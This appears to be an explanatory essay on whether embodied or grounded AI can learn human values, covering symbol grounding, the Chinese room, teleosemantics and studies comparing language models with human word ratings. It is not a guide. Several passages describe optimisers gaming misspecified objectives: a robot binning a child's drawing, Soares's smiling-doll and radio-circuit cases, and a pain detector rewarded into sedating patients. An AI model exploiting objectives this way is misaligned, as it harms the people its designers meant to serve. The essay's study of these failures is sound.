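# Can embodied and grounded AI learn what matters to people?

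## What do grounding, relevance and embodiment mean, and why might value learning need them?

Value learning means getting a machine to infer what people value from evidence, such as their choices and corrections, instead of writing those values in by hand. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Some philosophers, neuroscientists and roboticists think that value learning needs more than data, and that a machine will understand what matters to people only, or at least best, if its concepts develop from having a body, acting in an environment and predicting what both will do next. Most of their arguments come from embodied cognition, the view in philosophy and cognitive science that thinking depends deeply on the thinker's body.

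The claim runs together several things that a machine might achieve separately. An ordinary household chore is enough to pull them apart.

### Clearing the table

Suppose a family tells its home robot to clear the dinner table, and a child has drawn a picture on one of the dirty napkins. A guest helping to clear the table would set that napkin aside without being told. For the robot to do the same, four things have to go right.

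The robot's word "napkin" has to pick out the napkins on this table, in this light, and leave out the tablecloth. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol or internal state to the thing in the world that it is about. The robot then has to recognise that the crayon marks matter to the job, while ignoring the wine stain, the crease and the countless other ways this napkin differs from the others. Relevance is the bearing of a feature on what should be done here, for a given agent or person. The robot also has to predict that the parents would mind losing the drawing, which is knowledge of values, and that prediction has to govern what the gripper does, which is motivation.

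Each of these can fail while the others work. A robot that recognizes every object correctly will throw away the drawing if nothing in its processing distinguishes crayon from ketchup. Another robot might answer correctly, if asked, that the parents would be upset, but still throw the napkin away because only the number of cleared objects affects its choices. A robot that carries everything to a tray for people to sort will save the drawing without detecting it, so one success is weak evidence that any of these is working.

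The everyday question "does the robot understand?" blurs these distinctions. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, imagines two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes it from Newton's laws, ignoring air friction, and gets 76%. People who think understanding consists in performance will favour the table, while those who think it consists in the right internal structure will favour the formula. The review adds that some people also require a suitable causal history or subjective experience. Arguments for embodiment often rest on causal history, for example on the claim that a concept of napkins has to come from handling napkins. Experiments can address the separate question of whether a machine with that history treats the drawing any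 better.

*Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022), a report on a workshop at the Santa Fe Institute, distinguishes two questions that are both called the symbol grounding problem. The first is what fixes a signal's meaning. A frog strikes at small dark moving patches, and the same circuit would signal "fly" in a species that lives on flies and "ant" in a species that lives on ants, so nothing inside the frog's head determines which one the signal means. The second is what mechanism connects the signal to the eyes and the tongue so that the frog hits its target. An engineer building the table-clearing robot mostly needs to answer the second question, but a philosopher can grant that the mechanism works and still doubt that the robot means anything by "napkin".

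### What a written goal leaves out

Engineers often train a system to act by giving it a reward function, a rule that scores states or outcomes, and the system learns to maximise that score. Suppose the robot loses 10 points for every object left on the table and 1 point for every second it takes. Sweeping everything into the bin takes 60 seconds and scores −60. Checking each napkin and moving the drawing to the sideboard takes 75 seconds and scores −75. Leaving the drawing on the table loses 10 points, so that plan also scores worse than sweeping. The robot therefore sweeps the drawing into the bin without any malfunction. Its score doesn't depend on whether the drawing survives, so any time saved, however little, outweighs keeping it.

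Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave this diagnosis in general form. His main example is a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a program to recognise happiness from faces, voices and posture, and then have a powerful system produce as much recognised happiness as it could. The system would score highest by making enormous numbers of tiny, easily made dolls that mimic joy, an objection Hibbard later accepted. It would be following its instructions correctly, but "the goals do not contain information about all relevant dimensions", here the size and moral worth of the smiling things. Soares takes the mathematical version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If an objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables that describe an outcome, with *k* smaller than *n*, an optimiser will often push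 the remaining variables to extreme values, because doing so doesn't lower its score.

Adding penalties for specific mistakes does not help much. A penalty of 500 points for binning a child's drawing would save this one, if the robot could recognise it as a drawing, but it would not protect a phone number on the back of an envelope or a milk tooth wrapped in a tissue. Soares also describes an evolutionary algorithm used to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator on an abstract model of the circuit board that included every feature people had thought relevant. On real hardware, it used the board's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. This example counts against the expectation that contact with the physical world will bring a machine closer to human purposes, because that contact is what let the algorithm depart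 from what people intended.

Value learning is meant to close such gaps by letting the system infer the missing terms, for instance from outcomes that people have labelled good or bad. Soares argues that the same difficulty recurs in value learning, and his account involves three of the four achievements, most obviously relevance. Labelled examples cover the dimensions that their makers thought of, so a safe learner has to notice dimensions the examples leave out and ask about the right ones. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and asks whether the happy human-shaped things need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest.

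Grounding can mean keeping a system's labels connected to the things they refer to. Programmers might teach a system to value diamond by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the system later replaces its model of atoms with one of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find nothing in the new model that matches the old label, and become indifferent between almost all outcomes. Better sensors and limbs would not prevent this problem, because it arises inside the system's predictive model.

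Soares argues that a machine could work out exactly what its operators meant without being motivated to do it, just as people can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives. He allows that a system with a good enough model of people may already have the information needed to rank brains above breezes. The hard part would then be getting the system to use that information in the right way.

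Developers of language models already use one form of value learning, called training from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the model to produce answers that this network scores highly.

The case for embodiment comes from the problem of relevance, not from Soares's diagnosis, which doesn't mention bodies. A dinner guest can notice the drawing without first ruling out the wind, perhaps because living in a human body among other people has already narrowed down what could matter. In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon therefore recasts all of alignment as the problem of making what is relevant to humans relevant to AI. The underlying puzzle is how a system can pick out what is relevant without first examining everything that is not. It is known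 as the frame problem and is older than AI alignment.

### What counts as a body

Embodiment means having a body through which a system senses and acts. Such bodies differ in kind. The home robot has a physical body with a camera and an arm, and it can knock over a glass. A simulated body exists inside a program that imitates physics, where objects such as napkins are data and a reset undoes any accident. A living body maintains itself by taking in energy and repairing its own parts, and it dies if it stops. The home robot may drive to its own charging dock, but people still replace its battery and repair its joints.

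The difference matters because cameras and hands, real or simulated, might supply grounding, while a living body might supply motivation, since things can go well or badly for a creature that has to keep itself going. The language models of 2022 confidently mixed truth with invention, and some participants at the Santa Fe workshop speculated that the models had little regard for the truth because they had no stake in the world.

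Definitions of embodiment differ enough to cause disputes that are only about the word. *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) calls an entity embodied if it perceives its environment, acts on it, learns from it and adapts, and its examples include an intelligent router in a telecommunications network. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) defines embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, although it also mentions virtual embodiment elsewhere. Its example of an agent with no body is a language model that browses the internet, writes its own tools and earns money. That agent would probably count as embodied under the first definition.

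A graded definition avoids some of this. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) grades embodiment by how far an agent's surroundings can alter its sensors, limbs and decision rule. An ordinary simulated learner ranks low, because experience changes little about it except what it has learned. A simulated agent whose eyesight blurs unless it keeps finding some resource ranks higher, and living organisms rank highest. By this definition, a fragile simulated creature could count as more embodied than a well-protected industrial robot arm.

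Having a body also differs from being situated, which means interacting continuously with a particular environment. At Santa Fe, the roboticist Nick Cheney illustrated what a body contributes with a soft robotic hand, which moulds itself around an object without calculating where each finger should go. A soft hand would help the home robot pick up a napkin but would not help much with the drawing. For that, experience of a hundred earlier dinners with this family and the sight of other drawings on the refrigerator door seem far more useful. Some of the benefits that people attribute to having a body may come from this kind of familiarity.

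A smaller confusion comes from the word "generative", which has two senses. Generative AI refers to systems, such as language models, that produce text, images or actions after training on many examples. A generative model, in the older statistical sense, represents how observations arise, so it can predict or simulate them. A world model is a generative model that a system learns of how its environment changes in response to its own actions. Paolo and colleagues fault generative AI for learning from static data, then recommend building agents around a generative model that infers the causes of what the agent senses. These positions are consistent because they use the word in different senses. The home robot's world model might correctly predict that a paper napkin in a wet bin turns to pulp within the hour, but that prediction alone doesn't settle whether anyone would mind losing the napkin.

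### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

The strongest version of the claim is that no machine without a body will ever learn what matters to people. Christov-Moore and colleagues come close to it when they write that robust alignment "might only emerge from something that experiences these conditions of embodiment", by which they mean vulnerability and the constant possibility of death. Paolo and colleagues are more definite. In their view, only agents that live in the world and learn by interacting with it can achieve true understanding, which includes grasping the value of propositions that guide action. A single bodiless system that reliably learned what people value would refute a claim this strong.

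The fact that every creature known to care about anything has a body does not show that caring requires one. Ma and Narayanan make the same point about intelligence, which so far has been found only in organisms. Their conclusion that intelligence needs grounding but not a body is harder to apply to caring. By their definition, an algorithm that cares about nothing and only follows instructions can be intelligent, so they could be right about intelligence without settling the question about values. They do treat human feedback as a sort of grounding, because it lets a language model tell better answers from worse ones. In the dinner table example, such feedback is evidence about what people value, but it leaves open whether the word "napkin" refers to anything.

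The sufficiency claim is that a machine with the right body would also acquire the right values. Hardly anyone defends this outright. Cannon comes closest, but concedes that building machines similar to humans would not guarantee alignment. Ma and Narayanan do call embodiment sufficient, but for intelligence rather than values. The claim is still worth testing, because people assume it whenever they write that a machine raised among people would naturally come to share their values.

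A more modest claim is that embodiment helps. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) raises the possibility that systems that learn through continuous interaction with humans might develop representations that are "more naturally aligned". Discussion at the Santa Fe workshop supports a similar view about learning in general. Participants agreed that bodies and surroundings contribute greatly to human development, but disagreed about what machines need in principle. Millhouse and colleagues report much more agreement about what might be useful in practice, partly because moving around gives a system rich data from several senses.

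Paolo and colleagues give the fullest argument that embodiment would make alignment easier. They start from a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein with two kittens on a carousel. Both kittens received the same visual input, but one controlled the movement while the other only rode along, and only the active kitten developed normal vision. Paolo and colleagues argue that an embodied machine would likewise learn from the results of its own actions, in simulators and in the world, and would gather its own data. Developers could then stop editing huge data sets and concentrate on setting goals that reflect human values. They consider this job more straightforward, and think people have instincts for it from bringing up children and training pets. They add that embodied systems would still need oversight and guidelines to prevent unwanted behaviour.

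The reservation is justified, but it may not go far enough. The kitten experiment shows that self-movement matters for learning to see, which bears on grounding but is not evidence about values. Setting goals is also the step where Soares located the problem. The best illustration is Paolo and colleagues' own example of social media recommendation systems. They regard these systems as closer to embodiment than language models are, because the systems learn almost entirely from interaction with people and adapt to each of them. They think such systems offer more natural opportunities for alignment. But they also note that companies have set these systems the goal of capturing attention and maximising engagement, and they acknowledge that the result can be addictive behaviour and harmful content.

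## Do words need bodily experience to have meaning?

Before a machine can learn that a family treasures a child's drawing, its word "drawing" has to refer to drawings. Many people think this step requires a body, because people learn such words by seeing and handling the things they name. Language models learn words mainly from text, yet their developers already expect them to follow instructions about harm, consent and pain. If those words don't refer to anything for the model, it is hard to see how it could have learned what people value.

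### The Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out this difficulty in a 1990 paper, *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell his main example in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. A learner who knows no language has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters it looks up leads only to more strings, so it could memorise the whole book and never discover that one of them refers to horses. Harnad thought the AI programs of his day were in the same position, because they only rearranged symbols according to explicit rules, and any meaning in their output came from the people reading it.

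Harnad's remedy is to ground some words directly in the senses. A system first forms internal likenesses of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors, such as a horse seen from the side. It then learns a detector that keeps only the features that distinguish horses from other things, so it can identify a horse it hasn't seen before. When the system attaches the word "horse" to this detector, the word is connected to horses without relying on other words. The system can then combine grounded words to define new ones. In Harnad's example, a system that has grounded "horse" and "stripes" can define a zebra as a horse with stripes and recognise the first one it sees. He expected neural networks to learn the detectors and a conventional symbolic program to combine the words.

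Harnad (2023) reports in *Vector Grounding*, a blog post about language models, that someone who already knows what about 1,000 words refer to could learn every other word in a dictionary from definitions alone. But those first 1,000 must be connected to things by something other than words. He counts "apple" as directly grounded for anyone who can recognise apples and do things with them. A model that handles only text can't ground any word this way, however much text it has processed. Harnad thinks a language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it", provided it learned to recognise and handle what its basic words refer to and could match human performance over a lifetime. He says it is unclear which senses or what kind of body the robot would need.

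A correspondent objected to Harnad that language models might be grounded indirectly, through the people who wrote their text, much as blind people learn about colour from the sighted. Harnad replied that blind people can use such reports because they have already grounded other words in what they touch, hear and do. That seems right about blind people, but it leaves a gap in the argument about models. The dictionary example shows that a chain of definitions has to end in something other than words, without showing that it has to end inside the same learner. Most of the later disagreement is about whether it does.

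### The room and the octopus

Harnad built on an older thought experiment, the Chinese room. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with English instructions for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and his answers convince them that a Chinese speaker is inside. Searle concluded that running a program never amounts to understanding a language. The argument depends on the premise that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the set-up does either. Critics have long denied this, saying the understanding might belong to the whole arrangement of man, instructions and paper. Searle also thought a robot body would not help, since a camera would only send more symbols into the room.

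The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the idea for language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself, though it has no idea what a coconut is. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, and they assume that no one could work out that relation from the signals alone.

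They also predicted that the octopus would fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions like this, and in their own version of the story the castaways might never notice the switch. This change weakens the thought experiment a good deal. When the octopus was supposed to fail, anyone could check the argument against the behaviour of real systems. If the octopus may answer everything sensibly, the argument rests only on the intuition that its messages mean nothing, and someone who doesn't share that intuition has no other reason to accept it.

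### Reference without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can escape from the dictionary. The models compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of symbols, but a list of numbers that reflects only how words occur together looks just as cut off from horses. They call this the vector grounding problem, and they begin by separating five things that researchers call grounding:

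- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, such as "dog" to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to stored sights, sounds and movements, such as "football" to the feel of kicking.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do when they check that they mean the same thing.
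- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of facts, such as a medical database.

They argue that only referential grounding bears on whether a model's words are about anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees on this point but thinks the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that Harnad's remedy doesn't solve his own problem. Linking "horse" to an internal likeness of a horse joins two things inside the system, and someone still has to explain what makes the likeness about horses. Harnad, who says he only skimmed their paper, objects that by grounding he means the ability to recognise and handle the things themselves. That is a fair answer, since a robot that picks up an apple has dealt with the apple and not with a likeness of it. But skill alone doesn't settle what an internal state is about, as the fly-catching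 frog shows.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* bases its own solution on teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. The version published in a philosophy journal (2026) sets two conditions for a state to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, even if only through a long causal chain, and evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because it carried that information. On one common version of teleosemantics, a frog's internal state is about flies because catching flies kept the frog's ancestors alive.

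Text can supply the information, because the people who wrote it were looking at the world and acting in it. In a post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly. Training from human feedback can supply the selection. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney and a rater marks the answer down. Training adjusts the network so that states that track the actual capital have more influence on its answers. Those states persist because of a fact about Australia, so on this theory they represent that fact, even though the model has no body. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that learning to predict text might be enough in narrow domains. Networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game encode the positions of the pieces, and those encodings affect the moves they predict.

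The account of human feedback has a weak point, because raters reward answers they approve of, and they can be wrong or swayed by a confident tone. On this theory, a state that persists because it tracks what raters like would represent what raters like. So a model's state for "harm" might be about harm or only about what raters object to. The two nearly always coincide, and when they do, you can't tell from the model's answers which one the state represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a related possibility, that the contents of a model's states may be partly "alien" and match no human concept. For value learning, this uncertainty about what the states represent is a more serious worry than the octopus thought experiment, because it concerns how a system will behave in cases that nobody rated.

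Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude from their two conditions that a body is neither necessary for reference, as the Australian example shows, nor sufficient. Attaching a language model to a robot, so that its sentences become motor commands, gives its states no new referents, because success in moving things played no part in the model's training. They think vision-language-action models, which take in images and an instruction and output robot movements, are more interesting. Developers train systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics on images, language and records of the robot's own posture and movement together. Some of the resulting states persist because they help the robot bring about a particular result. A state for "napkin" might persist because it helped a gripper close on napkins. So a body can contribute to reference, but only when its actions have shaped the model's states.

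Reference of this kind may not be worth much by itself. One reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, asked how such a model differs from a PID controller, the kind of feedback device that keeps an oven at a set temperature. Engineers also select that device's internal states because they guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can perhaps accept the comparison, since they don't claim that language models understand anything or have minds. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what successful reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. In value learning, it has a limited but necessary role, because it allows an instruction to avoid causing pain to be about pain.

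### Meaning from other words, and from rules of use

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that words can have meaning without direct reference to things in the world. They defend conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Language models learn an enormous number of these relations. The theory is most convincing for words like "and" or "larger", because knowing what they mean is largely a matter of knowing what can be inferred from them. Much of the vocabulary of value is similar. People know most of what "unfair" means if they know that an unfair division gives somebody less than they are due, that this person has grounds to complain, and that a bigger share might put things right. None of this knowledge seems to require bodily experience. Words like "pain" and "red" are harder for the theory to explain.

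Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reply that human concepts play the roles they do because of sensory experience and social practice, and that a model that reproduces the pattern of relations has only a shadow of the meaning. This plausibly explains where human concepts came from, but it would take a further argument to show that a copy with a different origin has lost its content. Researchers can measure how closely the copy matches, including for words like "red".

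Reto Gubelmann's *Pragmatic norms are all you need* (2024) starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. Using a word properly means following the norms of a community of speakers. The paper argues that human feedback trains language models to follow such norms, so their words have meaning in the same way as people's words do, and the grounding problem doesn't arise for them.

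Floridi and colleagues object that following a norm differs from being a tool that norm-followers use. Gubelmann draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that people who make a claim take on a commitment, so others can ask for their reasons and hold them responsible. A chatbot can give reasons when asked, but it is harder to hold responsible. When Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger about a refund policy that didn't exist, a tribunal held the airline liable. Penalising the chatbot would have been pointless because, unlike an employee who gives bad advice, it had nothing to lose. But it isn't obvious why having nothing at stake should stop the word "refund" in its answer from meaning a refund. Floridi and colleagues would say that the passenger supplied that meaning.

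### Borrowed meaning

The main claim that Floridi and colleagues make is that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes to an answer. On the human route, a person in some situation *h* consults reliable text and can draw a set of claims from it, *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*). On the other route the person sends a prompt to a language model and reads its output as a set of claims, *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*). The model's answer is sound when

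*P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*),

that is, when every claim in the output is one that a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable sources. Anything else counts as a hallucination. A chatbot that states the real refund policy and adds an invented one fails, because one of its claims lies outside the human set.

Their diagram also has an arrow directly from people to the world, representing perception and action, but none from the model to the world. They argue that the model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, not that it is. When the model gets this right, that's because the people who wrote its training text had already connected the words to the city.

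This is hard to dispute as a description of what language models depend on. Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept that complete reliance on human intermediaries separates the models from animals. But the mathematics adds less than it might seem to. Floridi and colleagues draw their diagram without an arrow from model to world, so it can't prove that no such connection exists. Their definition of hallucination doesn't measure contact with the world either. For example, they count it as a failure when the payment company Klarna's customer service chatbot gives a user correct advice about Python code, because nothing in the company's own material supports the advice.

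They also allow that people who write about Paris may know it only through reliable documents and other people's testimony. So people can refer to Paris through a connection they borrow from others. Their objection must then be that all of a language model's connections are borrowed, and they need to explain why that would prevent its words from referring.

Floridi and colleagues offer little support for the hope that robots will do better. They treat a camera image as one more piece of human-made content, and they think a robot that learns to grasp objects is still finding statistical patterns in sensor data. They leave open whether a sufficiently rich coupling with the world could one day count as grounding. But human brains also receive signals about objects, not the objects themselves. If signals from a retina can ground a word and signals from a camera can't, something other than having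 a body must explain the difference. For Floridi and colleagues, that seems to be conscious experience.

### Whose feedback?

Ma and Narayanan take a position between these camps. They think that intelligence needs grounding but not a body. From five published definitions of intelligence they draw four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from its statistics alone. The other three require an environment that responds consistently to the agent's actions, but that environment can be digital. They leave open whether text alone can give words meaning. They also concede that a body makes intuitions about the physical world much easier to learn, and that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems.

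The argument about motivation bears most directly on values. Ma and Narayanan point out that a purely predictive model doesn't rank states as better or worse, because it has learned only which words tend to follow which. An agent with goals needs such a ranking, and they conclude that it has to come from grounding. They give survival as one example of such a goal, a very difficult one that happens to have required intelligence.

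This conclusion uses "grounding" to mean both connecting words to things and ranking some things above others. Connecting "poison" to poison establishes what the word refers to but not whether to avoid poison, since a murderer and a pharmacist can agree on the reference. A ranking can also exist without reference to anything outside a game. Programs that teach themselves chess, which are among Ma and Narayanan's own examples, learn to rank positions from wins and losses alone. The argument does establish that an agent needs a ranking from some source other than prediction.

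When a language model is trained from human feedback, its ranking of outcomes comes from the people who compare its answers, often workers who follow a company's guidelines. The bodiless agent that Ma and Narayanan imagine pursues income only because a cooperative human set that goal. In both cases the preferences belong to the people who give the feedback, and people who give none have no influence. Suppose the parents score the table-clearing robot every evening on how tidy the table looks. The robot then has a ranking of outcomes that is grounded in Ma and Narayanan's sense, but the child whose drawing went into the bin contributed nothing to it. That wouldn't change if the robot had better hands or connected the word "drawing" to drawings more reliably.

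### Might a body not be enough?

Masi (2026), in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience*, has the opposite worry from Ma and Narayanan. He accepts that senses, limbs and human feedback can improve what a machine does with words, and he thinks a body may well be necessary for meaning, but he doubts that it is sufficient. In his view, cameras and touch sensors would only give a language model a larger dictionary, with pixels added to the words. The model would still lack conscious experience, such as what it is like to taste an apple. Harnad tries to separate the question of how symbols get their meaning from the question of why anything feels like something. Masi thinks this is a mistake, because he takes understanding to be a kind of experience.

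Masi's most interesting evidence comes from Project Prakash, an Indian programme that treats children who were born blind. In one study, children aged 8 to 17 who had just gained their sight struggled to match what they saw to objects they knew by touch. They improved within days and were almost fully able to do it within months. Masi infers that meaning depends on combining different kinds of experience. The study does show that children have to learn how sight and touch correspond, but it fits Harnad's theory equally well, because he could say that the children were training new category detectors. It also can't separate the effect of experience from that of the accompanying nerve signals, because the children had both.

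Some evidence suggests that people can understand things without being conscious of them. People can process the meaning of words that experimenters have masked so that nobody reports seeing them. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can identify objects that they believe they can't see. Masi answers that the people in both cases may be conscious in some way that they can't report or remember. That might be true, but if he can always give this answer, no experiment on unconscious understanding could count against his thesis.

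It is also unclear what his thesis predicts about behaviour. Masi allows that one could imagine a machine that has a body and a rich predictive model of its surroundings, gets about successfully, and feels nothing. Elsewhere he expects that a machine without experience will eventually give itself away with an absurd mistake. If the imagined machine is possible, such a mistake is evidence of poor engineering and only weak evidence about consciousness. He grants that the errors of existing systems don't prove that they lack consciousness.

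Masi's discussion of feeling is more useful for the question of values than his account of words. He draws on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's research on basic emotions to argue that states such as fear and care are good or bad for an animal before it reflects on them. Bodily feelings such as hunger and pain then steer what it does. Such an animal ranks outcomes without a rater having given it the ranking. One can accept this and still reject his view that the word "apple" means nothing to a system that has never tasted one.

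### Referring to pain

Suppose a hospital trains a program to detect pain in patients who can't speak, using video and nurses' notes, and corrects it whenever it is wrong. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, the program's internal state refers to pain because it carries information about pain and training preserved it for that reason. Harnad would probably want the program to be able to act on what it detects, so the hospital could let it adjust the patients' medication. But the program is no better or worse off when a patient suffers. If the hospital later rewarded it for keeping the ward quiet, it could use the same accurate detector to decide whom to sedate.

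Having felt pain wouldn't necessarily fix this. A doctor born unable to feel pain can learn from patients what it does to them and work hard to relieve it, while a torturer uses what he knows of pain from experience to cause more of it.

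## What do models trained on text miss about human concepts?

Language models have to learn about pain from other people, like the doctor who has never felt it. Researchers can measure how closely a model's treatment of "pain", "flower" or "justice" matches what those words mean to people, whether or not the model's words refer to anything. To do this, they use large sets of human ratings collected by psychologists. If bodily experience matters to concepts, models should do worst on ratings of smell, touch and movement.

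### Rating the same words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on about 4,442 English words, using human ratings from two existing collections. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on general qualities, including how good or bad the thing is (valence), how exciting or calming it is (arousal) and how easy it is to picture. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a thing through each of six senses, including interoception (sensations inside the body), and through actions of five parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso.

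The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The sensory questions kept producing the reply that the model had no body, so the researchers instead asked how strongly humans experience each thing.

They measured agreement with rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the words in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. They also tested whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model fell short of that standard.

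| Model | General qualities (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 | 0 | 0 |

This standard is easier to meet than it sounds. Individual ratings are noisy, so a model that gives roughly the average answer will often match each person's ratings better than another person's ratings would. Failures are therefore more informative than successes, and most of the failures involve the senses and movement.

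Looking at one dimension at a time can miss how words relate to each other, so Xu and colleagues ran a second comparison. They treated each word's six sensory ratings as coordinates and calculated the distance between every pair of words, for each person and each model. Then they correlated the two sets of distances. If a person's ratings place "pasta" near "noodles" and far from "roses", the ratings of a model with similar concepts should do the same. They repeated the procedure for the general qualities and for movement.

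The two companies' models show different patterns, although Xu and colleagues summarise the result as a decline from general qualities to senses to movement. For OpenAI's models, agreement was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for general qualities, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For Google's models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both, with no reliable difference between senses and movement. All four models were clearly weak on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom describe their movements in writing, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. Their data can't distinguish these explanations, and only the second would be a reason to give a machine a body.

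Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on dimensions that people associate with vision, such as how easily they can picture something. The strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement across dimensions. For Gemini compared with PaLM 2, it accounted for 26%. But companies change many things between models and publish few details. It also isn't clear that GPT-4 was trained on images. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from about the same time and described it as trained exclusively on text.

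### Good, bad and exciting

Valence is the rating closest to value, and the models' valence ratings closely matched people's. Their correlations with the human averages were 0.93 for GPT-4, 0.90 for GPT-3.5, 0.87 for Gemini and 0.78 for PaLM 2. Xu and colleagues also compared the models with a separate set of human ratings, and the correlations were between 0.83 and 0.88 for three of the models but only 0.44 for PaLM 2.

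Xu and colleagues say that language also captures arousal at a human level, but the evidence for this is weaker. Correlations with human ratings were around 0.65 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini, but fell to 0.47, 0.43 and 0.15, respectively, on the separate ratings. Part of the drop probably comes from the question, because the two sets of human ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.6 on arousal.

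These results count against the strongest claim for embodiment, because GPT-3.5 learned without a body that people regard funerals as bad and holidays as good. On interoception, GPT-4 agreed with individual people almost as closely as they agreed with one another, falling short by about a tenth of a standard deviation. GPT-3.5 fell short by almost two standard deviations.

However, the models recovered only average opinions about isolated words. The Glasgow raters came from one university community and had a mean age of under 22. Presumably they would rate "napkin" as neutral, and matching that rating perfectly would teach a model nothing about a napkin with a child's drawing on it. Value learning also requires predicting what particular people would mind in particular circumstances, which ratings of single words don't test.

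### Newer models and trained ratings

OpenAI and Google have since replaced all four models, and newer models have closed part of the sensory gap. For *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions. These three scored between 0.85 and 0.88 on the sensory dimensions. Size made a large difference. Google's Gemma 3 scored about −0.09 with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and 0.70 with 27 billion.

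Movement remained difficult, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 0.39 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.12, below several much smaller models. This test had a single movement dimension, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they are consistent with the earlier results. On emotion, morality and social content, even the smallest models scored at least 0.58. Models trained on text seem to learn what is good, bad or upsetting sooner than they learn what things look and feel like.

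A model can also learn sensory and motor ratings directly. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on human ratings of English words. They then tested it on a separate set of words, comparing distances between words much as Xu and colleagues had. The model's agreement with people rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version they trained only on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved on English words and on movement. These models improved without gaining a body, so a high score is poor evidence that a model has bodily experience, and a low score is poor evidence that it needs any.

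### What comes to mind without a prompt

Rating questions specify which aspect of a word to consider, but Chlapanis and colleagues also ran an open-ended test. They gave the same 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each, following an earlier study with people. Another language model then sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, inner states and emotions, social content, and verbal associations. For "justice", for example, "relief" would be an emotion and "law" a verbal association.

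For each category, they correlated the share of people's answers with the share of a model's answers across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations. To score high, a model therefore has to give emotional answers for the same words that people do, not just the right number of them overall.

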